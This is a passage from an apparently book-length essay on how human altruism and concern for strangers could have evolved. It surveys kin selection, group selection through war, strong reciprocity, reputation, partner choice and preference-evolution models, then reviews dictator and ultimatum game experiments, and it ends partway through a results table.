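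The number of signatures shows how much research relied on Hamilton's theory, but not who was right. Part of the dispute was about what the critics had claimed. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, applied the 2010 model to insects with sterile workers and concluded that it neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, accused them of distorting the 2010 paper. Queller and colleagues took this reply to mean that the paper's argument was never that relatedness is unimportant, only that other factors decide the outcome when relatedness is high and constant. They answered that this was obvious from Hamilton's rule.

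Both sides of the debate over inclusive fitness agree that kin selection happens, and Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, finds some truth in each. The most general version of Hamilton's rule holds in every case because biologists calculate the benefit (b) and cost (c) from the changes that the rule describes. It therefore can't predict anything, much as a state-by-state breakdown of an American election can't predict the national result. But Birch thinks it is still useful for sorting explanations. If helping lowers a helper's lifetime reproduction and natural selection favours it anyway, the benefits must go disproportionately to others who carry the gene for helping.

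The simple version of Hamilton's rule works best when each act of help adds a fixed benefit. If two people can launch a boat only by pushing together, the benefit of pushing, b, depends on how common pushers are. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a family of rules with extra terms for such cases. All of them are mathematically correct, so he argues that biologists should choose the one that fits how help affects reproduction in the case at hand. Wild and West (2026) continue the dispute in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defending Hamilton's measure against a proposed replacement.

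I don't think this dispute matters much to the question of human motives. Anyone who accepts the numbers in the two-group example must accept that altruism spreads there, whichever notation they prefer. The reason altruists end up together matters more, because different causes favour different motives. If people recognize their relatives, selection can favour love for those particular people, whereas if people tend to stay near their birthplace, selection can favour kindness to whoever is close by. Other causes include war between groups and expelling people who break the rules.

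### Altruism and war

Bowles asked whether contests between groups could have made up for small genetic differences. He assumed that land was already full, so a group could grow only by taking over another's territory. In each generation, a group has probability k of facing a deadly contest, either with another group or with a natural disaster. Groups that fail die out, and the survivors double in size by settling the vacant land. The parameter λ measures how much altruists help a group survive. If λ is 1, a group of altruists always survives a contest and a group without any always fails. If λ is 1/2, their chances of survival are three in four and one in four, respectively.

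Bowles also allowed for customs such as food sharing and monogamy, which reduce differences in reproduction within a group. If members pool a share t of what they gain, an altruist falls behind her groupmates by only (1 − t)c. In large groups altruism then spreads when

F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > (1 − t)c/(2kλ).

Suppose altruism lowers a person's expected reproduction by 3 per cent, F_ST is 0.076 and λ is 1. Without pooling, groups must face a deadly contest about once every five or six generations for altruism to spread. If they pool two-thirds of their gains, which is Bowles's main estimate from food sharing among foragers, one contest every 16 generations is enough. If λ is 1/2, contests must be twice as frequent in both cases.

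So altruism could have evolved genetically in this way, but this depends on the pooling and on the estimates of F_ST and the frequency of contests being roughly right. Robert Boyd, in a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, accepts that such customs could help keep altruism stable but questions whether they are enough to explain its origin. Bowles treats pooling as a convention that each member has an interest in following, so his explanation of altruism relies on an existing equilibrium.

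This model favours a motive to make sacrifices for one's group, especially when it is in danger. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) adds hostility towards outsiders. Each trait has a disadvantage on its own. An altruist in a peaceful world makes sacrifices for her groupmates, but her group conquers nobody. A selfish person who hates outsiders misses chances to trade with them, and in a war he would rather let others do the fighting. Altruists who are also hostile to outsiders will start wars and take risks to win them. In simulations of conditions meant to resemble those of early humans, neither trait could survive alone, but the two could evolve together by making conflict more common.

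This is a much darker prosocial motive. Ann's w might be well above zero for members of her own group and below zero for everyone else, in which case she would accept a loss to make an outsider worse off.

Whether this happened depends partly on how often early humans fought. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *With Love Comes War* reports that conflict may have caused a share of their deaths up to ten times that caused by Europe's twentieth-century wars. But group selection also requires altruistic groups to fight less altruistic ones. *The cancellation effect at the group level* contains models in which cooperation evolves much less easily when groups compete mainly with their neighbours. A successful group's neighbours may be its own offshoots, and just as cooperative. The Enga of Papua New Guinea, for example, fight wars within their own ethnic group.

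### How punishers could survive

Models of this kind can work without war. In *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000), Bowles and Gintis describe a group whose members can work or shirk and who share the output equally. Some members care only about their own reproductive success. The others are strong reciprocators, who enjoy punishing shirkers and find work less burdensome when more of the group are reciprocators. Watching someone puts the watcher at a disadvantage, and the group expels any shirker it catches.

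If there are too few reciprocators, everyone shirks and nobody keeps watch. If there are very many, the reciprocators all work without supervision, and the selfish members shirk unpunished. In between, the selfish members always shirk, while reciprocators sometimes shirk and sometimes keep watch. The amount of shirking settles at the level where a reciprocator's expected satisfaction from punishing just makes up for the effort of watching. If the satisfaction of punishing a shirker is worth five times that effort and watching always exposes a shirker, members shirk a fifth of the time on average.

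Selfish members have more children than reciprocators in the same group, but they also shirk more, so the group expels more of them. These effects balance at some mixture of the two types. In one simulation, about a fifth of the whole population remained selfish. The members need not be relatives, because expulsion brings altruists together. In an earlier version, Bowles and Gintis (1998) cite Hamilton for the view that common ancestry matters to altruism only because it has this same effect.

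Bowles and Gintis's model leaves out a third type of person, who works as willingly as a reciprocator but never keeps watch. The group would expel her no more often than it expelled reciprocators, and she would save the effort of watching. She should therefore have more children than they do, and her type should gradually replace them until too few people were left to punish anyone. Bowles and Gintis would need some further reason why people who work willingly also keep watch.

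They also leave out reputation, on the grounds that forager bands have a high turnover of members. Data on the Agta partly support this. Dyble and colleagues scored the stability of membership in 11 camps between visits, from 0 (complete turnover) to 1 (no change), and the average was 0.51. But the average Agta adult has relatives in about four of the 15 camps, and newcomers generally need a family tie to join one. A camp might therefore already know that a newcomer had just been expelled from another camp for shirking.

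Bowles and Gintis describe the behaviour they are trying to explain as more punishing than kind. Their reciprocators care about fellow reciprocators and get satisfaction from hurting shirkers. In the model, reciprocators have no concern for outsiders or for members who have broken the group's rules.

### Competition between customs

Cultural group selection is selection between groups that differ in their customs, whether or not they differ in their genes. Migrants bring their genes with them, which makes neighbouring groups genetically similar. But migrants often adopt the customs of the people they join, so the groups can stay culturally distinct. *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared neighbouring groups and concluded that selection between large groups was more plausible for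 culture than for genes.

Handley and Mathew asked people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya about 49 social norms. The share of variation that lay between groups, a cultural version of F_ST, ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups. Culture makes group selection easier, but even at 0.215 a custom of pure self-sacrifice would need benefits nearly five times its costs, more than the three times in our usual example.

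Cultural group selection works more easily when a custom is already an equilibrium. Handley and Mathew imagine one people who don't steal livestock from anyone who shares their customs, and another who spare only their relatives. The first people lose less to theft, so they grow faster and attract more migrants and imitators. They don't have to be altruists, because thieves face punishment. A member of the second people has no reason to adopt the better custom alone, because his neighbours would still steal from him. The Turkana, one of the four peoples Handley and Mathew studied, punish warriors who show cowardice on a raid by beating and fining them.

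If this process has been at work, people should cooperate most readily with those whose customs resemble their own. Handley and Mathew tested this with short stories in which a character could help or harm someone from another group. When cultural F_ST, a measure of the cultural difference between two groups, rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a person would approve of cooperating fell by nearly half. Geographic distance had no significant effect, but it was so closely correlated with cultural difference (0.93) that the two are hard to separate. The study also measured approval of cooperation, which may differ from actual behavior.

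The Rendille were more willing to help the Samburu, a larger and militarily stronger people, than to help another Rendille clan, whose customs were closer to their own. Handley and Mathew point out that the Rendille need to stay friends with the Samburu, which fits the equilibrium explanation better than cultural similarity does. But cooperation declined least across ethnic lines in stories about a hungry woman and an injured man. These stories may have aroused sympathy that didn't depend on the victim's group, although Handley and Mathew acknowledge that people might have learnt norms about relief food and hospitals from the Kenyan state.

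Culture could also have shaped people's genes. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* presents a model in which a capacity to internalize norms evolves first. Groups then come to behave very differently while remaining genetically similar, and finally cooperation rises steeply. This is close to the account Vromen attributes to advocates of strong reciprocity. It predicts that people will sincerely care about following whatever norms they grew up with, and that their concern will extend to strangers only if those norms do.

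### Combining repeated play with group competition

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated repeated play and group competition separately and then together. In the game, two players start with one unit each. The first player sends any part of her unit to the second, and the amount sent is doubled. The second player then does the same in return. A player's strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. Escalators tend to return more than they got, and de-escalators tend to return less. Players with an ambiguous strategy return more after a small transfer and less after a large one.

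When pairs from the same group played 100 rounds and groups did not compete, escalators often spread, but cooperation never lasted. Once everyone was sending nearly everything, nobody had room to escalate, so the strength of a player's disposition to escalate hardly mattered and drifted at random. Eventually ambiguous players could invade, and de-escalators then replaced the ambiguous players. Playing 1,000 rounds or quadrupling the transfers made little difference. Reciprocity did far better in Nowak's simulations, but his players could only give or keep, so nobody could give slightly less than their partner.

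Competition between groups also usually failed to produce cooperation within groups by itself. It succeeded only if few people migrated, the richer group almost always won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. Combining competition with repeated play produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects, under a wide range of conditions. Repeated play made mutual generosity a fragile equilibrium within a group, and competition then favoured groups that were still in that equilibrium over groups that had fallen out of it.

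In Efferson and colleagues' model, only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups (an F_ST of 0.04 to 0.07). Because transfers only doubled in value, unconditional altruists would have needed an F_ST above 0.5. Much smaller differences were enough because repeated play already gave people a reason to reciprocate. Group competition selected among equilibria, the role Binmore gives to fairness norms. If Efferson and colleagues are right, Krasnow and Delton are wrong to propose that repeated dealings alone can explain why people evolved to be generous even in one-off encounters.

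Efferson and colleagues also ran the game once with real players from two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. Players who moved first sent more to members of their own group. Players who moved second tended to escalate with their own group and de-escalate with the other, the same pattern that evolved when the two processes were combined. This fits a fairly specific prediction well. But the players had grown up with local customs about how to treat each group, which could have produced the same pattern without any evolved difference in motives.

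The simulated players have strategies but no feelings, so the model can't show whether people are generous to their own group out of affection, loyalty or habit. It doesn't predict hatred of outsiders either. Dealings with other groups had little effect on players' reproduction, so selection on behaviour towards outsiders was weak. The evolved players sent outsiders little at first and answered a generous transfer with a smaller one. They treated outsiders better than a purely selfish player would, but selection had done little to favour this better treatment.

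## Models in which reciprocity and reputation produce concern for others

People usually reciprocate because they feel grateful, guilty or fond of someone, and seldom because they have weighed future payoffs against present ones. Several theorists have argued that reciprocity and reputation favoured the evolution of these feelings.

### Emotions that regulate reciprocity

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers began with the conditions under which selection would favour helping an unrelated individual who might later return the help. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, the two must trust each other and be likely to meet again, and the help must require little of the giver and be valuable to the recipient. Trivers then proposed that many human emotions evolved to regulate such exchanges.

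In his account, sympathy grows with the other person's need, so people help most when a small sacrifice does a lot of good. Gratitude makes people return favours, and return more when the giver made a large sacrifice. Anger at cheats protects generous people from exploitation. Guilt moves a cheat to make amends before she loses a valuable partner.

Guilt could also stop the cycle of retaliation that a single mistake sets off between tit-for-tat players. If Bob had kept by accident, guilt would lead him to accept Ann's retaliation as deserved and go on giving. He would give up 1 unit by not retaliating but gain 3 in the next round, because Ann would have no reason to keep again.

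Sympathy of this kind is a real prosocial motive, but it may be rather conditional. Trivers cites an experiment in which people who had broken an expensive machine were more likely than others to volunteer for a painful study, but only if someone had found out. He also expected some people to fake sympathy and guilt, and others to get better at detecting the pretense.

### Reputation

In 1998 Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund worked out how much people must know about one another for indirect reciprocity to sustain giving. Suppose everyone gives, except to people they know to be cheats. Let q be the chance that a potential giver knows Ann's record. If Ann gives when she should, she pays c and receives b, so she gets b − c. If she always keeps, only people who don't know her record give to her, so she gets (1 − q)b on average. Giving is better when

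q > c/b.

In our example, others must know Ann's record more than a third of the time. The discount factor had to exceed the same threshold in the repeated game, because in both cases Ann saves c by keeping and risks losing b later.

Ann also needs a way to refuse a known cheat without looking like one herself. Schmid (2021) describes eight social norms, the "leading eight", that make this possible because people who follow them judge an action by more than whether the person gave. But misunderstandings disrupt these norms more than they disrupt the best strategies of direct reciprocity. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that people who apply the same norm can still disagree about someone's reputation when information is private or unreliable. These disagreements can make cooperation break down. Huebner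 (2025) proves that full cooperation can be an equilibrium even when opinions differ, but, like the folk theorem, this proves only that such an equilibrium exists.

Reputation alone doesn't explain why Ann would care about Bob. She benefits when people see her give, so if she were purely strategic, she would first check whether anyone was watching.

### Sincerity and the choice of partners

The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) why sincere feelings might do better than strategy. In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Taking a day off to go to court would cost Jones $300 in earnings, so if Jones cares only about money, Smith can safely steal it. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to give up the $300. Guilt can work in the same way. Two people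 who open a restaurant together may each have chances to cheat the other unseen, so each wants a partner who would feel too guilty to do it.

This works only if other people can recognise the feeling and pretenders can't easily imitate it. Suppose half the population are sincere and give to anyone who seems sincere, while the other half pretend to be sincere and never give. If people judge one another correctly four times out of five, a sincere person averages 0.7 per meeting in our donation game and a pretender averages 0.3. If they are right only three times out of five, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so pretenders do better.

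Frank expects honest and dishonest people to coexist. When almost everyone is honest, people stop checking, and pretenders spread until checking becomes worthwhile again. In an experiment he ran with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, students who had talked for half an hour predicted one another's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, though with many mistakes.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber apply a similar idea to fairness in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013). In their theory, people compete to be chosen as partners. Suppose Ann and Bob can earn 10 together, and either could leave, lose 1 while searching, and expect to split 10 evenly with someone else. Neither will accept less than 4. The easier it is to find another partner, the closer this minimum gets to 5. Selection favours a taste for fair division because people lose partners if they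 demand too much and income if they accept too little.

Baumard and his colleagues argue that this taste should be sincere. A calculating person must work out each time who might be watching and what she could lose, and a single error could ruin her reputation. A person who wants to be fair avoids this risk. I find this plausible for people with similar alternatives. But if Bob could get only 2 elsewhere, Ann could keep nearly 8, and under the theory selection would favor a desire for an even split much less strongly.

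### When preferences themselves evolve

Frank's argument is largely informal, but economists have built models in which selection acts on preferences. Each player inherits a preference and acts on it, but has children in proportion to her material payoffs. Concern for others can then evolve only if it raises the material payoffs of those who have it.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated 10,000 such players, all selfish at first. Players could see how much their partners cared about others, and each pair played an equilibrium of the game with payoffs adjusted for both players' concern for each other. In one version of their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Players with w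 below 1/9 always defect, and those with w above 1/4 always cooperate. Those in between cooperate if they expect their partner to cooperate.

These conditional cooperators allow concern for others to evolve because they refuse to cooperate with selfish players, who therefore do worse than players who care about others. But no type dominates permanently. Two conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators do better and spread. Selfish players can then exploit the unconditional cooperators, and once selfish players are common, conditional cooperators recover.

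The result does not hold in our donation game, where both thresholds are w = 1/3. Ann's gift costs her 1 and gives Bob 3 whatever he does, so neither player's willingness to give depends on what the other will do. Conditional cooperators can exist only if cooperating achieves more when the other player cooperates too. Salahshour and Couzin also assume that players can see one another's preferences perfectly, which they acknowledge is realistic only in some settings, such as in small groups or where people have reputations.

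Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull dropped the assumption of visible preferences in *Homo Moralis* (2013). In their model, nobody can see what anyone else wants, but people may meet their own type more often than chance would predict. The index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1/2 for siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents. A player with the preferences that Alger and Weibull call *Homo moralis* values an action x, when her partner does y, at

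(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is her own payoff, and π(x, x) is what she would get if her partner acted as she does. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about doing what would be best if both did it.

In the donation game, she gives if κ is at least c/b, which is 1/3 in our example. Alger and Weibull proved that, under fairly general conditions, selection favours κ = σ. Siblings (σ = 1/2) therefore give to each other and cousins (σ = 1/8) don't, which matches Hamilton's rule.

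The motive of *Homo moralis* is closer to a sense of duty than to an altruist's kindness. Suppose two people must both push to launch a boat. Each gains 3 if it launches, and anyone who pushes loses 1 in effort. If Bob isn't pushing, an altruist won't push either, because she would tire herself without helping him. *Homo moralis* will still push if κ is above 1/3, because it gives weight to what would happen if both pushed.

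If people meet at random and can't see one another's preferences, σ is 0 and selection favours selfishness. So in one-off meetings between unrelated strangers, selection can favour concern for others only if cooperative people have some way to find each other or people show some outward sign of their preferences. Reputation and partner choice could provide both.

### Mistaking a partner for a stranger

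Concern for strangers might also evolve because, as Krasnow and Delton argue, turning away a future partner is a worse mistake than helping someone who never returns the favor. A simple calculation shows how unlikely a second meeting can be before generosity stops benefiting the helper.

Suppose Ann will meet Bob again with probability p. If they meet, they will have ten more rounds, in which Bob gives only if Ann gives now. Giving today costs Ann 1 whether or not they meet again. If they do, it gains her b − c = 2 in each round, or 20 in total. She should give when 20p > 1, or when p is above 5 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, she will probably never see Bob again, but she still does better on average by giving.

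Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated this problem with populations of 500 over 10,000 generations. In the runs described here, half the pairs met once and the other half played a repeated game. Each player got an imperfect clue about which kind of pair she was in and worked out which was more likely. Players also inherited a probability of cooperating when they believed the meeting was a one-off. This probability started near zero and could change by mutation.

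In simulations with b = 3 and c = 1, the clues first made this belief wrong 16 per cent of the time. Players evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the meetings they believed were one-offs if repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent if they averaged ten. When clearer clues made the belief wrong only 7 per cent of the time, players still cooperated in 47 per cent of these meetings if repeated games averaged ten rounds. The arithmetic above explains these results fairly well. Five rounds leave four after the first, so the threshold for p is 12.5 per cent. For ten rounds it is about 5.6 per cent. In all three cases p is above the threshold, though only just in the last.

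The biologists McNally and Tanner criticized one assumption behind these results, that a player who defected in the first round of a repeated game would also defect in every later round, even after it was obvious that she would keep meeting the same partner. They pointed out that a hesitant player could defect at first and cooperate later. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) concede that this would weaken selection for generosity, but maintain that selection would still favor it.

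I think the objection is more serious than that. Suppose Bob plays tit-for-tat, and Ann keeps at first but starts giving if they meet again. She gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second, when Bob retaliates, and then they cooperate. She now does better by giving at the first meeting only if p, the chance of meeting again, is above 1/3. If it is 16 or 7 per cent, selection would favour keeping. Delton and colleagues add that hesitant strategies can't describe people, who are often generous at once, but that generosity is what the model is supposed to explain.

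Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, objects that cooperating isn't always best in a repeated game. Such games have many equilibria, so people do better if they learn the local norms. Efferson and colleagues found that repeated play by itself often failed to sustain any cooperation, which would leave Ann with no future gains to protect. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, call the general model "exceedingly flexible". It can predict a lot of generosity or almost none, depending on how long relationships last and how easily people forgive. The basic argument still seems sound to me, but the 5 per cent threshold holds only if one early refusal ruins the relationship.

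### Is generosity to strangers a mistake?

A simpler theory is that we treat strangers as if we will see them again because our ancestors almost always met people more than once. Generosity to strangers would then be a maladaptation, meaning it lowers reproductive success in modern conditions. Fehr and Henrich (2003) argue against this theory in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*

Fehr and Henrich point out that people readily distinguish strangers from partners. In one experiment, players who could punish each other contributed 95 per cent of their money to a public good when groups stayed together, and 60 to 70 per cent when groups met only once. In another, 82 per cent of responders in an ultimatum game demanded more when they could build a reputation for toughness. They also asked 120 participants in one-shot games whether they had believed the instructions about anonymity and new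 partners, and 96 per cent said yes.

This evidence counts against a crude version of the theory, in which people can't tell one-time encounters from repeated ones. It doesn't refute Delton and colleagues' model, in which players can also tell the difference and still give when they believe they will meet someone only once. Delton and colleagues add that the beliefs people report may not be the ones that guide their behaviour. Fehr and Henrich had complained that appeals to unconscious beliefs are too vague to test, and I think they are right unless someone specifies in advance which cues should change people's behaviour.

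Fehr and Henrich also doubt that our ancestors rarely met strangers. Among the !Kung, an adult with mature children had about 24 exchange partners on average. Visiting them meant travelling through an area of at least 10,000 square kilometres where well over a thousand people lived. During a drought in 1952, seven San groups gathered at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Many Australian peoples had rituals for bringing strangers into camp and usually killed strangers who did not perform them.

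If our ancestors met many strangers, they needed to know whom to trust. But they could still have gained by being generous if more than one stranger in twenty became a partner as valuable as Bob. The danger of violence is a bigger problem for this explanation. If one stranger in twenty would exploit Ann's openness and do her harm worth 20, her average loss from being generous would be 2, and the threshold for p would double to 10 per cent.

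Their evidence from other primates is weaker. They argue that chimpanzees also live in small groups, yet don't mistake strangers for allies. But they say that cooperation between unrelated individuals is far less developed in other primates than in humans, so chimpanzees have fewer cooperative habits to misapply.

Fehr and Henrich think that much of people's behaviour in experiments results from evolved psychology, and they favour models that combine genes and culture. Alexander (2005), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Strong Reciprocity*, gives culture a larger role. To repay a gift, a person has to see it as a benefit and believe the giver intended it. To punish a cheat, she has to believe the cheat broke a norm. Alexander argues that these judgements need only our general ability to think about beliefs and desires, although he accepts that evolved emotions such as anger help motivate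 people. If he is right, people raised with different norms could treat strangers very differently.

### Motives that switch off and motives that don't

If Ann no longer needs Bob and nobody can find out how she treats him, a concern for reputation alone would give her no reason to help him. The emotions Trivers described might last longer between old friends, since gratitude is a response to past favours, but he expected people to feel them mainly in relationships that could benefit both sides.

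Delton and colleagues' simulations produced two possible psychologies. In the runs described earlier, players gave even when they believed they wouldn't meet again. In a second set, players always defected if they believed this, but they evolved to need very strong evidence to believe it. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of meetings that really were one-offs and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. Someone with this second psychology would stop giving once the evidence was overwhelming.

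In Frank's theory, Ann is a valuable partner because her conscience keeps her from cheating even when she could get away with it. Her feelings must therefore last when nobody is watching, and the same is true of the sense of fairness in Baumard and his colleagues' theory. But neither theory requires these feelings to last once Ann no longer needs partners. People choose her for how she feels while she depends on them, and they would find it hard to tell in advance that she would stop caring if she became independent.

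*Homo moralis* has the least conditional motive, because κ doesn't depend on who is watching or whether Bob can repay Ann. But selection could still give her a high κ towards relatives and neighbours and a κ of zero towards people she meets at random. Salahshour and Couzin's model produces both unconditional cooperators and people whose cooperation depends on how much the other person cares about them. If Ann were the second type, she could lose interest in Bob because he was selfish, but not merely because he had become useless to her.

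We can't use these models to predict what Ann would do if she became completely independent, because selection acts only on situations that arise. Suppose one version of Ann has a w of 0.4 towards everyone, while a second has the same w towards anyone she has at least a 1 per cent chance of needing and a w of 0 towards everyone else. If that chance never fell below 1 per cent for their ancestors, both versions would have behaved identically, and selection could have produced either.

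## One-shot experiments: what people give when nothing can come back

In one-shot experiments, researchers pair strangers for a single game, keep their names secret, pay everyone in private and send them home. Advocates of prosocial motives regard generosity in these games as their best evidence, because the players have no future dealings to protect.

### Gifts, refusals and punishment

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of 616 versions of the dictator game. On average, dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money. About 64 per cent of them gave something, 17 per cent split the money equally and 5 per cent gave it all away.

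These gifts are surprising even if people care about strangers. In the donation game, Bob gets three units for each one Ann gives up, but in the dictator game the other player, often a fellow student, gets only one dollar for each dollar the dictator gives up. A dictator with a w of 0.5, who values a stranger's dollar at half her own, would be very warm-hearted, but she still wouldn't give anything unless she thought the other player needed the money more than she did.

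Many economists have therefore explained the gifts by a dislike of inequality. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, a player who is ahead loses β units of satisfaction for every dollar of her lead. Giving away a dollar costs her $1 and shortens her lead by $2, so she gives if β is above 1/2, and keeps giving until the shares are equal. But many dictators give more than nothing and less than half, which this simple version doesn't predict.

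Proposers in an ultimatum game may make good offers only out of caution, but responders' refusals are harder to explain by self-interest. Fehr and Henrich report that responders in industrialized societies are very likely to refuse less than 20 per cent of the money. If the total is $10, a responder who gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8 acts as though her w towards him were below −0.25. Responders generally say they refused because the offer was unfair. Experimenters have seen such refusals in Israel, Japan, Russia, Indonesia, the United States and many European countries.

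Fehr and Henrich also rely on a prisoner's dilemma in which player B sees player A's move before choosing her own. In their example, each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 0. Whatever A has done, B can give up 2 to raise his payoff by 5. If she simply put a weight w above 0.4 on his payoff, she would cooperate whether he had cooperated or defected.

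Few people seem to give regardless of what the other player did. In one-shot experiments where one player moves after the other, usually with several levels of cooperation to choose from, between 40 and 60 per cent of second movers give more when the first mover gave more, and nothing when the first mover gave nothing. Often another 40 to 60 per cent give nothing whatever the first mover does. The first group are generous only to people who have treated them well, as the theory of strong reciprocity predicts.

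Strong reciprocators should also punish people who mistreat somebody else, and Brodbeck and colleagues count this third-party punishment as a form of strong reciprocity. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested for it in 2004. A dictator with 100 points could share them with a recipient who had none. An onlooker with 50 points could then pay 1 point to remove 3 from the dictator. When dictators gave less than half, about 60 per cent of onlookers paid to punish them.

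The method may explain much of this result. The onlookers had to state in advance how they would respond to each possible gift, which encourages people to think the experiment is about punishment. In a 2013 experiment that Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough designed to avoid such problems, victims of unfair treatment punished the offender, but witnesses did not. The witnesses mostly envied the offender's gains. People who only imagined witnessing the unfairness seem to have overestimated how angry they would be. Third-party punishment is therefore much weaker evidence than the refusals.

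### The experimenter and the recipient as an audience

Players who don't know each other's names may still feel watched, most obviously by the experimenter. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues introduced a double-blind procedure for the dictator game. Dictators opened their envelopes in private, and some envelopes had never held any money, so the experimenter couldn't tell who had given nothing. Giving fell by about half. The drop suggests that many dictators give partly to look decent to the experimenter, though some laboratories have found a smaller effect. Fehr and Henrich reply that many players still reciprocated in several reciprocity experiments that also hid individual choices from the experimenters.

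The recipient also learns what the dictator gives. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 to divide with an anonymous person in the same room. After the dictators had decided, but before the recipients had heard of any game, the researchers unexpectedly offered to let the dictators take $9 and leave. If a dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and would never learn that there had been money to divide.

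A dictator who cares only about how much money she and the recipient get should not accept this $9 offer. She could keep all $10 if she is selfish, or keep $9 and give $1 if she is generous. Yet 20 of the 61 dictators took the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had just decided to give something. The other three had planned to keep all $10 and still paid $1 to hide that choice.

In another version, recipients never learnt of the game, whatever the dictator did. Any gift came with a note that thanked them for their time and mentioned an additional payment. Only 1 of 24 dictators took the $9 and left. If people had been leaving just because the experimenter offered the option, or because they disliked having to choose, they should have left this version too. Many of the original givers seem not to have wanted a stranger to think badly of them, even one who would never know who they were.

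Dana and his colleagues propose a formula for this motive. A dictator who gives m out of $10 has a satisfaction of

10 − m − a|μ − m|,

where μ is the gift she thinks the recipient expects and a is how much she minds departing from it. Suppose μ is $5. If a is above 1, she gives $5 and keeps $5, but she would much rather have the $9 and a recipient who expects nothing. If a is between 0.2 and 1, she keeps all $10 but would still pay a dollar to escape his expectations.

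The formula explains the people who left. It is less able to explain the 26 dictators who decided to give and kept to that decision, since anyone who gives $2 or more to meet an expectation should prefer to leave. Some of them may have cared about the recipient, and others may have thought it shabby to take back a gift.

The version with the note gives a better measure of concern for others. Of the 24 dictators, 13 gave something, although the recipient would never know that another player had given him anything. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game, but in samples this small the difference could be chance. These dictators had no reason to worry about the recipient's opinion, but they may still have worried about the experimenter's.

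People also avoid requests for help outside the laboratory. Dana and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner in which a caller who sounded African American telephoned white liberals and conservatives. He would say he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, then would ask them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Gaertner concluded that they were more anxious not to seem racist. If they had simply wanted to help people in trouble, they would have stayed on the line to find out what he needed.

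### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let dictators avoid learning how their choice would affect the other player. One group could either take $6 and give the other player $1, or take $5 and give the other player $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

For a second group, there was an even chance that the other player's payoffs were reversed, so he would get $5 if the dictator took $6 and only $1 if she took $5. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but nearly half didn't. Among the dictators who actually faced the first group's payoffs, fewer than two in five chose the equal split.

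A dictator who cares enough about the other player's payoff to choose fairly should also click to see it. If she values each dollar he gets at w dollars of her own, she prefers $5 each to $6 for herself and $1 for him when 5 + 5w is more than 6 + w, which means w is above 1/4. If she doesn't look, her best choice is the $6, which is worth 6 + 3w to her on average. If she looks, she can choose $5 each in one case, and $6 for herself with $5 for him in the other. That is worth 5.5 + 5w on average, which is more than 6 + 3w whenever w is above 1/4. So if everyone who chose fairly in the first group had done so out of concern for the other player, fair choices should have been just as common in the second.

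Later experimenters found the same pattern under double-blind conditions, so concern about the experimenter's opinion probably isn't the main cause. A dictator who doesn't look may be protecting her opinion of herself. She may also be following a norm that forbids knowingly harming someone but doesn't require her to find out whether she is. These motives are hard to tell apart because both let her take the $6 with a clear conscience.

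### Giving when one could also take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) kept the recipient fully informed and varied what the dictator could do. Students at the University of Maryland got $5 each, and the dictators got another $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could give away up to $5. In two other versions, they could either give up to $5 or take money from the other player, with the amount they could take set at $1 in one version and anything up to $5 in the other. The last version also let them take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by working for half an hour on a charity's mailing.

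| What dictators could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Share of the money they controlled that went to the other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | 27% |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | 22% |
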